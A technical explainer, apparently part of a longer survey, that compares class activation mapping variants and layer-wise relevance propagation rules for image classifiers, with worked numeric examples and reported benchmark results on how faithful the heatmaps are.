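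The division is exact only among the locations of the last feature map. Each activation in that layer depends on a large part of the photograph, usually much more than the block of pixels it covers after enlargement, so the enlarged map looks more finely divided than the calculation justifies.

### A map with four locations

As a simple example, suppose a network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, and its last convolutional layer has only two channels and four locations. The input is a photograph of a hen. One channel responds to the head and the other to feathers, and both have a weight of 1 in the score for "hen".

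| | Head | Breast | Wing | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head channel | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feather channel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Map before the ReLU | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The channel means are 2 and 1.5, so the score is 3.5, which is also the sum of the map. Every derivative is ¼, so a picture of the gradient alone would be uniform. The difference between the head and the tail therefore comes entirely from the activations.

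Dividing the map by its maximum for display gives 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. A threshold at half the maximum keeps only the head, although the other three locations contribute 43% of the score. A threshold at 20%, which Zhou and colleagues use to draw their boxes, keeps all four. The map is right in both cases, but a reader who sees only the higher-threshold picture would conclude that the network ignored the feathers.

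Besides the display, three things can make the marked region small: training that requires only the most distinctive part of an object, the multiplication by activation size, and the ReLU.

### Training that needs only one part

When the training loss depends only on class labels, learning more features of a hen does little to reduce it once the network can tell hens from the other classes. Zhou and colleagues show class activation maps that mark the heads of a hen and of a briard (a breed of dog), the plates of a barbell and the bell of a bell cote.

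They argue that the type of pooling affects the concentration on small regions. With average pooling, if the head channel also responded to the breast with an activation of 4, its mean would rise from 2 to 3, which would raise the score. With max pooling, the channel's output would stay at 8, its largest activation, so training would not encourage it to respond to the breast. They trained a version of GoogLeNet with each type, and the top-5 localisation error was 43.00% with average pooling and 45.26% with max pooling. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and part of it may come from classification, where average pooling also did slightly better (a top-5 error of 13.2% against 13.9%).

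Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, went further and erased the distinctive part. They wanted to train a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, using only the class labels of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark with 20 object classes. They trained a classifier that started from VGG-16, made a class activation map for each training image, and painted over the region covered by the top 20% of the map with the mean pixel value of the training images. They then retrained the classifier on the altered images and repeated the procedure until training no longer converged properly. In their example of a dog, the classifier picks out the head first, and the body only after the head has been erased.

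Wei and colleagues combined the erased regions into outlines and trained the segmentation network on them. The network reached a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 55.0% on the validation images and 55.7% on the test images. This measure is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. An earlier method had reached 52.7% without any pixel-level outlines, and 55.5% with region proposals trained on such outlines. Wei and colleagues also used a separate saliency detector to find the background and an extra learning step to clean up the outlines, so the gain isn't due to erasing alone.

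The experiment shows that a dog's body is enough to recognise a dog. But the network was retrained after each erasure, so the map of the body describes a different network, one trained on images with the heads erased. The map is therefore not evidence that the original network used the body and that CAM failed to mark it. Wei and colleagues locate the problem in the classifier, which they say relies on a small and sparse region, so the compact map may well have described the classifier correctly.

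In *Hide-and-Seek*, Singh and Lee (2017) hid random patches of the training images, so the network had to find other parts of the object when the most distinctive one was missing. They used whole images at test time and reported better localisation on ImageNet than earlier methods trained without bounding boxes. Their method works with any localisation network and changes only the training images, so the improvement has to come from what the network learned, and the heatmap again covers more of the object because the network uses more of it.

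These efforts may have achieved less than it seemed at the time. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, pointed out that the methods for widening the maps used full location labels to choose their settings and final models, although the task is supposed to be done without such labels. They gave every method the same small set of labelled images, separate from the test images. Under these conditions, the five most recent methods brought no major improvement over plain CAM. All of them also did worse than a baseline that trained on the labelled images instead of using them to pick settings.

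The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), argues that the task is ill-posed if only image labels are available. For example, if every photograph labelled "train" also shows tracks, a network that recognises the tracks fits the labels just as well as one that recognises the train. The labels don't indicate where the train ends, so the network doesn't have to learn its boundary, and a heatmap can't supply that information.

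### Activation size and the ReLU

In the hen example, the head gets four times the value of the tail because its channel responded four times as strongly. With a linear end to the network, this is correct. Set the head activation to zero and the score falls by 2; set the feather activation on the tail to zero and it falls by 0.5. The multiplication makes the map more compact than the gradient, and it also makes the map a better answer to the question of where the 3.5 came from. In VGG-16 the product is less trustworthy, because the later ReLUs can switch when an activation changes a lot. (A strong activation may also support several classes at once, so that objects of different classes compete in the same photograph, but this doesn't upset the sum for any one class.)

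The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM removes negative contributions. Suppose the hen stands in front of a pond, and a third channel responds to water at the wing and the tail, with activations 0, 0, 4 and 4. Water is evidence against a hen, so let the channel's weight be −1. It then adds −1 at each of these two locations. The map becomes 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the score drops to 1.5. After the ReLU, the map is 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, which sums to 2.5, more than the score. The wing and the tail now appear to have had no effect on the score.

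Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative locations are likely to belong to other objects in the photograph. Without it, their top-1 localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Other objects probably don't explain all of this large increase, since most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, as Selvaraju and colleagues note. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 could explain some of the rest. If a map has the values 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, rescaling moves 0, which means no evidence either way, to 0.2. This is above the 15% of the maximum at which they cut their maps, so plain background would end up inside the box.

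Their other variants suggest that localisation error is a poor guide to whether a map is correct, because two of them lowered the error without bringing the map closer to how the network computes its score. Replacing the gradient with the signal from guided backpropagation lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%, but made the maps worse at distinguishing classes. Taking the absolute value of every derivative lowered it further, to 58.19%.

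### Scaling and cutting for display

A threshold set at a fraction of the maximum depends on the single location with the highest value. If the head activation of the hen doubles to 16, the original two-channel map becomes 4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The feathers still add 1.5 to the score, but each of their locations is now at 12.5% of the maximum, so even a 15% threshold removes them. To draw a box, both groups then keep only the largest connected patch, so a second patch elsewhere on the object is discarded however much it contributes to the score. It would be more informative to keep the locations that together account for a chosen share of the score. For the original hen, the head and any two of the other locations account for 86%.

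The choice of boxes can matter more than the choice of heatmap. On the ImageNet test set, CAM gave Zhou and colleagues a top-5 localisation error of 42.9%, against 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues, who used pixel gradients. Zhou and colleagues then kept the same network and maps but changed how they chose their five boxes. They drew a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third, instead of one box for each of the top five. The error fell to 37.1%, a larger improvement than that from pixel gradients to CAM.

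Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that the problem Choe and colleagues had described persisted. Researchers were still choosing models using validation images with bounding boxes, and even estimating the threshold from the test set's boxes. When Murtaza and colleagues chose the model from class labels alone and the threshold from the image itself, localisation got significantly worse. Someone explaining a single prediction usually has no bounding box either, and so has no principled way to choose the threshold.

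The resolution of the final feature maps also affects localisation. The original GoogLeNet, with 7 by 7 maps, classified better than the version with 14 by 14 maps, but its localisation error was higher, at 49.34% against 43.00%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the coarser grid. Selvaraju and colleagues describe two failures that look similar but have different causes. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marks two people's faces but not their clothes, which they attribute to faces being the most distinctive part. In another, it misses thin bicycles, which they attribute to the 14 by 14 grid.

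### Averaged gradients and places the network ignored

Grad-CAM can also mark too much. The trouble starts when the weights differ from one location to another, as they do if a fully connected layer follows the feature maps directly, without average pooling. Here is a single channel in such a network, with a bias of zero:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
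| Activation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight (= derivative) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Activation × own weight | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × mean weight) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The score is 6, and all of it comes from location 1. Grad-CAM marks location 2 just as strongly, although the network multiplies the activation there by zero. Averaging the weights can also hide locations that contribute to the score. With activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0 and weights of 2, −2, 0 and 0, the score is 4, but the mean weight is 0, so the map is blank.

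Draelos and Carin identified this error and proposed HiResCAM, which leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own derivative:

$$\tilde{L}^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}.$$

If a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the derivatives are that layer's weights. HiResCAM's products of derivatives and activations are then the terms that the network adds up to get the score, so its map sums to the score minus the bias. The proof applies only to maps computed at the last convolutional layer, with a single fully connected layer after it. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. The two methods are identical for a network with average pooling, so Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without it.

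On the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, the distance between each map and the locations the network had used was zero for HiResCAM in every class and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because the proof defines the locations used as the HiResCAM map. The Grad-CAM distances do show that its error occurs in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

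People tended to prefer Grad-CAM's incorrect maps to HiResCAM's. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had made which, and collected five answers to each of three questions. Grad-CAM's highlighted area more often looked bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object in 18. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the hand-drawn outlines. For the ResNet, the mean intersection over union was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM, and for the DenseNet it was 29.4% and 28.9%.

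Grad-CAM sometimes makes the patch too small rather than too big. For potted plants, workers judged the HiResCAM patch to be bigger in 68% of answers. In one photograph, Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had used only the plant itself to recognise it, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the scene. For two lung findings in chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. A doctor who trusted Grad-CAM would have wrongly suspected a defect in the network.

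### Dropping the negative gradients

Two widely used variants change the weights to cover more of the object. According to Dekdegue and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ computes its channel weights from positive derivatives only, to try to find several objects of one class. LayerCAM, according to Eshghi and colleagues, uses the positive derivatives at each location separately, which lets it collect detail from earlier layers. It resembles HiResCAM without the negative derivatives.

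In the example of the hen in front of the pond, the network uses average pooling and the water channel has a derivative of −¼ at every location, so LayerCAM drops that channel before adding up the rest.

| | Head | Breast | Wing | Tail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM after the ReLU | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| LayerCAM | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

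LayerCAM highlights the whole hen, but the wing and tail, which on balance lowered the score, now look as supportive as the breast. Grad-CAM++ loses the water channel in the same way. Covering the whole hen is useful for segmentation, but LayerCAM's map explains the score less faithfully than Grad-CAM's.

### Region-CAM and Fusion-CAM

*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) uses gradients and activations separately. At several depths of the network, it sums the positive derivatives of all channels at each location, then combines the resulting maps into one. A clustering algorithm sorts each layer's locations into ten groups with similar activations, and the method replaces every map value in a group with the group's average. It does this first for a deep layer, whose groups separate object from background, and then for earlier layers, whose groups follow the object's edges.

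They compared the result with older methods in two ways. On the PASCAL VOC training images, they measured the overlap with the true outlines, both at each method's best threshold and averaged over all thresholds. On ImageNet, they hid every part of a photograph where the map exceeded 85% of its maximum and measured how often VGG-16 still classified it correctly. With nothing hidden, VGG-16 was right 70.02% of the time.

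| Method | mIoU, best cut | mIoU, average over cuts | Top-1 accuracy after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.51% | 26.78% | |
| Grad-CAM | 44.83% | 25.64% | 62.53% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.61% | 26.75% | 65.31% |
| LayerCAM | 54.02% | 26.59% | 68.45% |
| Region-CAM | 60.12% | 38.39% | 57.16% |

LayerCAM leads CAM by 7.5 points only when the threshold is well chosen. The lead disappears when scores are averaged over all thresholds, because LayerCAM gives high values to a few scattered points and low values to the rest. Region-CAM keeps its lead on both measures, so it does cover objects better.

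Most of that comes from averaging within groups, before which the overlap was 54.09%. In a separate test on ImageNet, the share of photographs with both the right class and a good box was 43.1% before averaging and 51.7% after it, compared with 43.6% for Grad-CAM. Cai and Abhayaratne justify the averaging by assuming that points in one group carry the same information about the object and should therefore have the same value. The network may still draw unequally on these points, even if the assumption is plausible for objects. If the four locations of the hen form one group, averaging turns the contributions 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.875 each. The total is still 3.5, so the averaged map satisfies conservation as well as the original did, but it gives the head and the tail the same share of the score.

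The test with hidden regions hides every pixel above 85% of a map's maximum, so the hidden area varies between methods, although the test seems to give better evidence because it measures an effect on the network. A map with nearly equal values over a large region hides most of that region, whereas a map with a sharp peak hides very little. For the hen, the original map would hide the head and the averaged one the entire bird. The order in the last column, from scattered LayerCAM to evenly filled Region-CAM, is what one would expect if the larger drops came simply from hiding more of the photograph. A fair comparison would hide the same number of pixels for every method.

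Fusion-CAM gets its wider coverage by combining two maps. One is a Grad-CAM map without its lowest 10% of values. The other comes from Score-CAM, which uses no gradients. Score-CAM masks the photograph with each enlarged feature map and weights that feature map by the resulting class score. Fusion-CAM then weights each of the two maps by the network's class score for only the parts of the photograph that the map marks, compared with the score for a black image. It takes the larger value where the two maps agree and moves toward their average where they differ.

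Dekdegue and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50. Their main measure, Average Drop, is how much confidence the network loses when the photograph is multiplied by the heatmap. On ImageNet it was 13.25% for Fusion-CAM, 20.13% for Score-CAM and 26.32% for Grad-CAM. This measure favours wide heatmaps, because a map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and get a perfect zero. It also closely resembles the masking test that sets Fusion-CAM's weights. A related measure, the share of photographs for which masking raises the network's confidence, is harder to satisfy by marking everything. Fusion-CAM also did best on this measure, with 42.25% against 30.15% for Grad-CAM.

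The deletion test, a common benchmark for faithfulness, removes pixels in order of their marked importance, and a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored better on ImageNet (18.23 against 19.26 for Fusion-CAM), but Fusion-CAM scored better on PASCAL VOC 2007 (25.67 against 32.63). The fused map therefore seems good at marking enough of the photograph for the network to recognise the class, but less consistent at ranking the pixels. Fusion-CAM is also slower, taking about four seconds per image compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

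Dekdegue and colleagues attribute the incompleteness of gradient-based maps to noise and saturation in the backward pass. In a standard ResNet-50, however, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. If Grad-CAM is applied to that layer, as it usually is, the derivative of the class score is constant across each feature map and can be neither noisy nor saturated. Parts of the object are missing from such a map because the activations there were weak, evidence against the class outweighed them, or the display cut those parts off.

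Sometimes a map is useful because it is narrow. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on photographs from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM marked faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. They then balanced the training photographs and trained a new network, which did well on a balanced test set. Its maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. A method that marked the whole person would have produced nearly the same map for both networks.

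## Relevance propagation and the conservation of the output score

Class activation mapping divides the class score exactly, but only among the locations of the last feature map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues the division back through the earlier layers until every pixel has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for both neural networks and bag-of-words models, an older family of image classifiers.

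### From the class score to the pixels

LRP starts after an ordinary forward pass. The output unit of the chosen class gets a relevance equal to its score, and the other output units get zero. If the network ends in a softmax, the user removes it first, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes for a network that recognises people by their walk. Each unit $j$ then sends a part $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ of its relevance to each of its inputs $i$, and an input adds up the parts it receives from all the units above it:

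$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The first equation requires every unit to hand on exactly what it has. If all units do so, the total is the same in every layer:

$$S_c = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}.$$

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, including the conservation rule, rather than by one formula, so algorithms that produce different heatmaps can all count as LRP.

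Their first formula for the parts copies the proportions of the forward pass. Unit $j$ received the amount $z_{ij} = m_i w_{ij}$ (activation times weight) from input $i$, so it returns relevance in the same proportion:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

This proportional rule is also called LRP-0. It needs no derivatives, so it works even for units whose output is discontinuous. In a ReLU network without biases, it gives the same map as gradient times input.

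Guided backpropagation gave a misleading result for the small network $S = h_1 - h_2$, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and both inputs equal to 1. Relevance propagation splits the score of 1 into 2 for $h_1$ and −1 for $h_2$. The unit $h_1$ then passes 1 to each input, and $h_2$ passes its −1 to $x_1$. In total, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, which is right because $x_1$ cancels out of the score.

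### The same relevance, split in different ways

The proportional rule is only one way to satisfy conservation. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write $z^+$ for a contribution with negative values set to zero and $z^-$ for one with positive values set to zero. Then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \ \beta \ge 0.$$

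With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive contributions receive relevance. The gamma rule keeps the negative contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write it as

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left( z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+ \right)}\, R_j.$$

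At $\gamma = 0$ this is the proportional rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$.

Suppose a unit with no bias receives 6, 3 and −4 from its three inputs, so its activation is 5, and suppose its relevance is also 5. No one recommends the last three rows of the table as rules.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
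| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 6.67 | 3.33 | −5 | 5 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 4.29 | 2.14 | −1.43 | 5 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 2.31 | 1.15 | 1.54 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Everything to input 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every row conserves the relevance, but conservation fixes only the total, so the relevance of input 3, which held the unit back, can be anywhere from −5 to +1.67. Bach and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a conserving decomposition is neither unique nor sure to be meaningful. Their counterexample splits the relevance by absolute size, which gives every input's relevance the same sign as the output. They also suggested that a larger positive contribution should never get less relevance than a smaller one, but all seven rows meet this constraint too.

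Input 1 contributed twice as much as input 2, and all four real rules give it exactly twice as much relevance. Under any of these rules, an input that supplies most of a unit's positive contribution also receives most of its positive relevance. If a heatmap is biased toward strong activations because they contribute a lot, conservation cannot correct that bias.

The treatment of negative contributions matters more as the number of layers grows. In $S = h_1 - h_2$, the rule with $\beta = 0$ assigns nothing to $h_2$ and the whole score of 1 to $h_1$, where it is divided equally so that both inputs get 0.5. The sum is correct, but the input that cancels out receives as much relevance as the one that determines the score. Guided backpropagation has the same flaw for a similar reason, since both methods drop negative terms before they can cancel positive ones.

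Excitation backpropagation, which Jianming Zhang and colleagues published in 2016, arrives at this rule by way of probability. It imagines a walk from the output unit down to the pixels. At each unit the walk moves to one of the inputs, with a probability proportional to activation times weight, and it never takes a connection with a negative weight. The heatmap shows how likely the walk is to pass through each location. If it reaches the unit in the table with probability 0.6, it continues to input 1 with probability 0.4, to input 2 with probability 0.2 and never to input 3. Probabilities add up to 1 in each layer, so this too is a conserving method. As long as activations are not negative, its map equals the LRP map with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, up to a constant factor. (A contrastive version subtracts the map of competing evidence.)

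### Deep Taylor decomposition

If conservation doesn't determine which propagation rule to use, the choice needs another justification. Montavon and other developers of LRP proposed one in 2017, called deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, reconstruct it step by step before they criticise it.

It begins by comparing the image $x$ with a second point $\tilde{x}$ at which the output is zero, called a root point. If the network is linear between the two, then

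$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a whole network this is impractical. Imperceptible changes to an image can alter the output a great deal, so the nearest root may differ from the image by a pattern that means nothing to a person. Finding a root at all can be hard, and the gradient is noisy in deep networks. Montavon and colleagues therefore applied the expansion to one unit at a time.

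For an active ReLU unit, the derivatives are simply its weights. Start at the unit's input $x$, move in some direction $v$ until the unit's sum reaches zero, and call that point the root. The shares come out as

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j} v_{i'}}\, R_j,$$

so each choice of direction produces a rule. Let the unit in the table have activations 3, 3 and 2 below it and weights 2, 1 and −2, which gives the contributions 6, 3 and −4 again.

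| Direction | Root point | Relevance | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the activations | (0, 0, 0) | 6, 3, −4 | Proportional |
| Along the activations with positive weights | (1.33, 1.33, 2) | 3.33, 1.67, 0 | $z^+$ (same as $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) |
| Along the activations, doubled where the weight is positive | (0.86, 0.86, 1.29) | 4.29, 2.14, −1.43 | $\gamma = 1$ |
| Along the weights | (1.89, 2.44, 3.11) | 2.22, 0.56, 2.22 | $w^2$ |

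For layers that receive ReLU outputs, the 2017 proposal was the $z^+$ rule, because its root has no negative activations and is therefore an input such a layer can receive. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ fits this scheme less well. Its split of 6.67, 3.33 and −5 corresponds to the root (−0.33, −0.33, −0.5), whose negative values no ReLU layer can output.

Using these rules in a deep network requires assuming that the relevance of a unit is its activation times a positive constant. The constant then cancels from the formula, so the rules derived for a single layer can be used in every layer.

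### A separate rule for pixels

Unlike activations, pixels can be negative, because networks usually receive them with the average colour subtracted, and a pixel value of zero doesn't mean that nothing is there. The proportional rule gives a pixel with the value zero no relevance, even if the filter responded to its darkness.

For unrestricted input values the 2017 proposal was the $w^2$ rule, which divides relevance by squared weight and disregards the pixel values altogether. For pixels with a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $h$ there is also a bounded rule. Its direction leads from the pixel's value toward $l$ where the weight is positive and toward $h$ where the weight is negative, so that

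$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l\, w_{ij}^+ - h\, w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - l\, w_{i'j}^+ - h\, w_{i'j}^- \right)}\, R_j.$$

Suppose a filter has weights 2, 1 and −1, the pixels are 0.5, 1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the unit's activation and relevance are both 2.

| Rule | Pixel 1 (0.5) | Pixel 2 (1) | Pixel 3 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 1 | 0 |
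| $w^2$ | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bounded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The bounded rule gives the black third pixel a share of the relevance because a white pixel in its place would have lowered the activation from 2 to 1. This is sensible, but the rule measures each pixel against the least favourable value it could have had, while the proportional rule measures it against zero.

### The critique by Sixt and Landgraf

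Reviews have cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf argue that it doesn't justify that trust. The theory doesn't specify the root point, which determines the relevance map. For the unit above, giving all 5 points of relevance to input 1 corresponds to the root (0.5, 3, 2), and equal shares correspond to (2.17, 1.33, 2.83). Neither root contains a negative activation, so the argument for the $z^+$ rule would also allow both of these arbitrary splits.

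For deep networks they prove a stronger result. The expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant, and working layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region. If the root stays fixed while the input moves slightly within the region, the result is the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root, so the noisy gradient that the method was meant to avoid returns. If the root moves with the input, the formula gains an extra term for the root's movement. The theory hardly restricts this term, so a suitable choice can justify any heatmap.

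They also checked whether the usual rules meet the theory's condition that root points lie in the same linear region as the input. They computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a network with random weights and three ReLU layers of ten units each. For each of the four rules tested (proportional, $\gamma = 1$, $w^2$ and $z^+$), some roots had a different gradient from the input and therefore lay outside its linear region. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and larger networks should do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

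The proofs mean that the theory can't be cited as evidence that the $z^+$ rule or the gamma rule ranks pixels well. They don't show that either rule produces bad heatmaps, and a rule without a derivation may still rank pixels well. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the choice of rule is left to the user. They quote a 2019 review by the LRP developers that recommends asking people what kind of explanation they find most understandable.

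*Playing the network backward* offers a newer foundation by treating the backward pass as a two-player game on an enlarged version of the network. Plain gradients and the whole alpha-beta family correspond to different equilibria of this game. This puts sensitivity and contribution methods in one framework, but each equilibrium gives a different map, so someone still has to choose which equilibrium to use.

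### Where relevance leaks

In practice LRP often conserves the score only approximately. One leak is deliberate. If positive and negative contributions almost cancel, the proportional rule divides by a number close to zero. A unit that received 6, 3 and −8.9 has a sum of 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would become 60, 30 and −89. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

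$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)}\, R_j.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ the shares shrink to 5.5, 2.7 and −8.1, which add up to 0.09, so the rule has absorbed nine tenths of the relevance. For the unit with contributions 6, 3 and −4, it absorbs one sixth and leaves 5, 2.5 and −3.33. The loss is greatest where positive and negative contributions most nearly cancel, and the finished heatmap doesn't show it.

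Biases are a second leak. Add a bias of −1 to the same unit, so that its activation and relevance drop to 4. There are at least three ways to proceed:

| Treatment of the bias | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its own share of −1 | 6 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| Leave it out of the denominator | 4.8 | 2.4 | −3.2 | 4 |
| Spread it evenly over the inputs | 5.67 | 2.67 | −4.33 | 4 |

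Bach and colleagues spread the bias evenly across the inputs in their linear classifier example, and Binder and colleagues leave it out of the backward pass. Both choices make the relevances sum to the output score by assigning the bias's contribution to the inputs. The first row describes the unit more accurately but does not conserve the score.

The alpha-beta rule also fails to conserve relevance when a unit has no negative contributions. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive inputs receive twice the unit's relevance and no negative inputs offset the surplus, so the total doubles unless the software handles this case separately. Transformers process an image or a text as a sequence of pieces, and they take the position of each piece as a separate input. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers overlooked these position inputs and so violated conservation.

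### Batch normalisation and canonisation

Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation after a convolution. During training, it keeps the activations of each channel in a similar range. After training, it is a fixed calculation that subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a spread $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned number $a$ and adds a learned number $c$.

Passing relevance through the normalisation unchanged can mark the wrong inputs. Suppose a convolution adds the contributions of three inputs to get $z = 6 + 3 - 4 = 5$, and the normalisation, whose learned multiplier can be negative, turns this into $8 - z = 3$. If the relevance of 3 passes through the normalisation unchanged and the convolution then uses the rule with $\beta = 0$, the inputs get 2, 1 and 0. But the first two inputs lowered the final value, and only the third raised it.

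Canonisation prevents this by rewriting the network before LRP begins. It merges the normalisation with the neighbouring convolution, whose weights and bias become

$$w' = \frac{a}{\sigma}\, w, \qquad b' = \frac{a}{\sigma}\,(b - \mu) + c.$$

The merged layer computes the same output. Its contributions are now −6, −3 and 4 with a bias of 8, and the rule with $\beta = 0$ correctly gives all the relevance to input 3. Binder and colleagues treat this merger as a standard assumption for LRP.

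The need for such a repair reflects a more general weakness, which is that LRP contributions depend on how a network calculates the score as well as on the function it computes. Suppose one network adds 6, 3 and −4 in a single unit, while another first adds 6 and −4 in an intermediate unit without a ReLU and then adds the 3. Both compute the same function. With $\beta = 0$ and a relevance of 5, the first network's inputs get 3.33, 1.67 and 0, but the second network's get 2, 3 and 0, so the order of the two positive inputs is reversed. Canonisation would remove this difference by merging the two steps, but it can't merge steps across a ReLU. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites a published counterexample in which two networks compute the same function with differently arranged ReLUs and get different LRP maps.

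### Choosing a rule for each layer

Using the $z^+$ rule in every layer after the first, as proposed in 2017, gives tidy heatmaps that hardly depend on the class. Later practice mixes rules. In the version that Sixt and Landgraf describe, the fully connected layers near the output use the proportional rule and the convolutional layers use $z^+$. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested such a mixture on object recognition networks. They report that rules chosen by layer reflect the model's reasoning better than a uniform rule and improve the maps' ability to locate objects and tell classes apart. The gain in telling classes apart makes sense, because the negative weights of the last layers, which distinguish one class from another, now enter the calculation. The gain in locating objects is weaker evidence, because it only shows that the maps cover the object better.

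*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* also uses the mixture, on networks that classify images of tissue. It applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the final layer and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Leaving aside biases, an epsilon of 1 absorbs about 5% of the relevance at the output when the score is 20, and half when the score is 1.

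*EVO-LRP* observes that rules are matched to layers using intuitions that nobody has rigorously tested, and replaces these with a search. It uses one type of rule throughout VGG-16 but gives each layer its own $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$. An evolutionary algorithm tries up to 300 generations of 100 settings on 64 ImageNet photographs and keeps the settings that score best on a chosen measure. "Faithfulness" here is the correlation between the relevance of a group of pixels and the change in the output when those pixels are hidden. "Sparseness" is how concentrated the map is, and "sensitivity" is how much the map changes under slight noise (lower is better).

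| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LRP-0, not tuned | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| EVO-LRP, alpha-beta | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| EVO-LRP, epsilon | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

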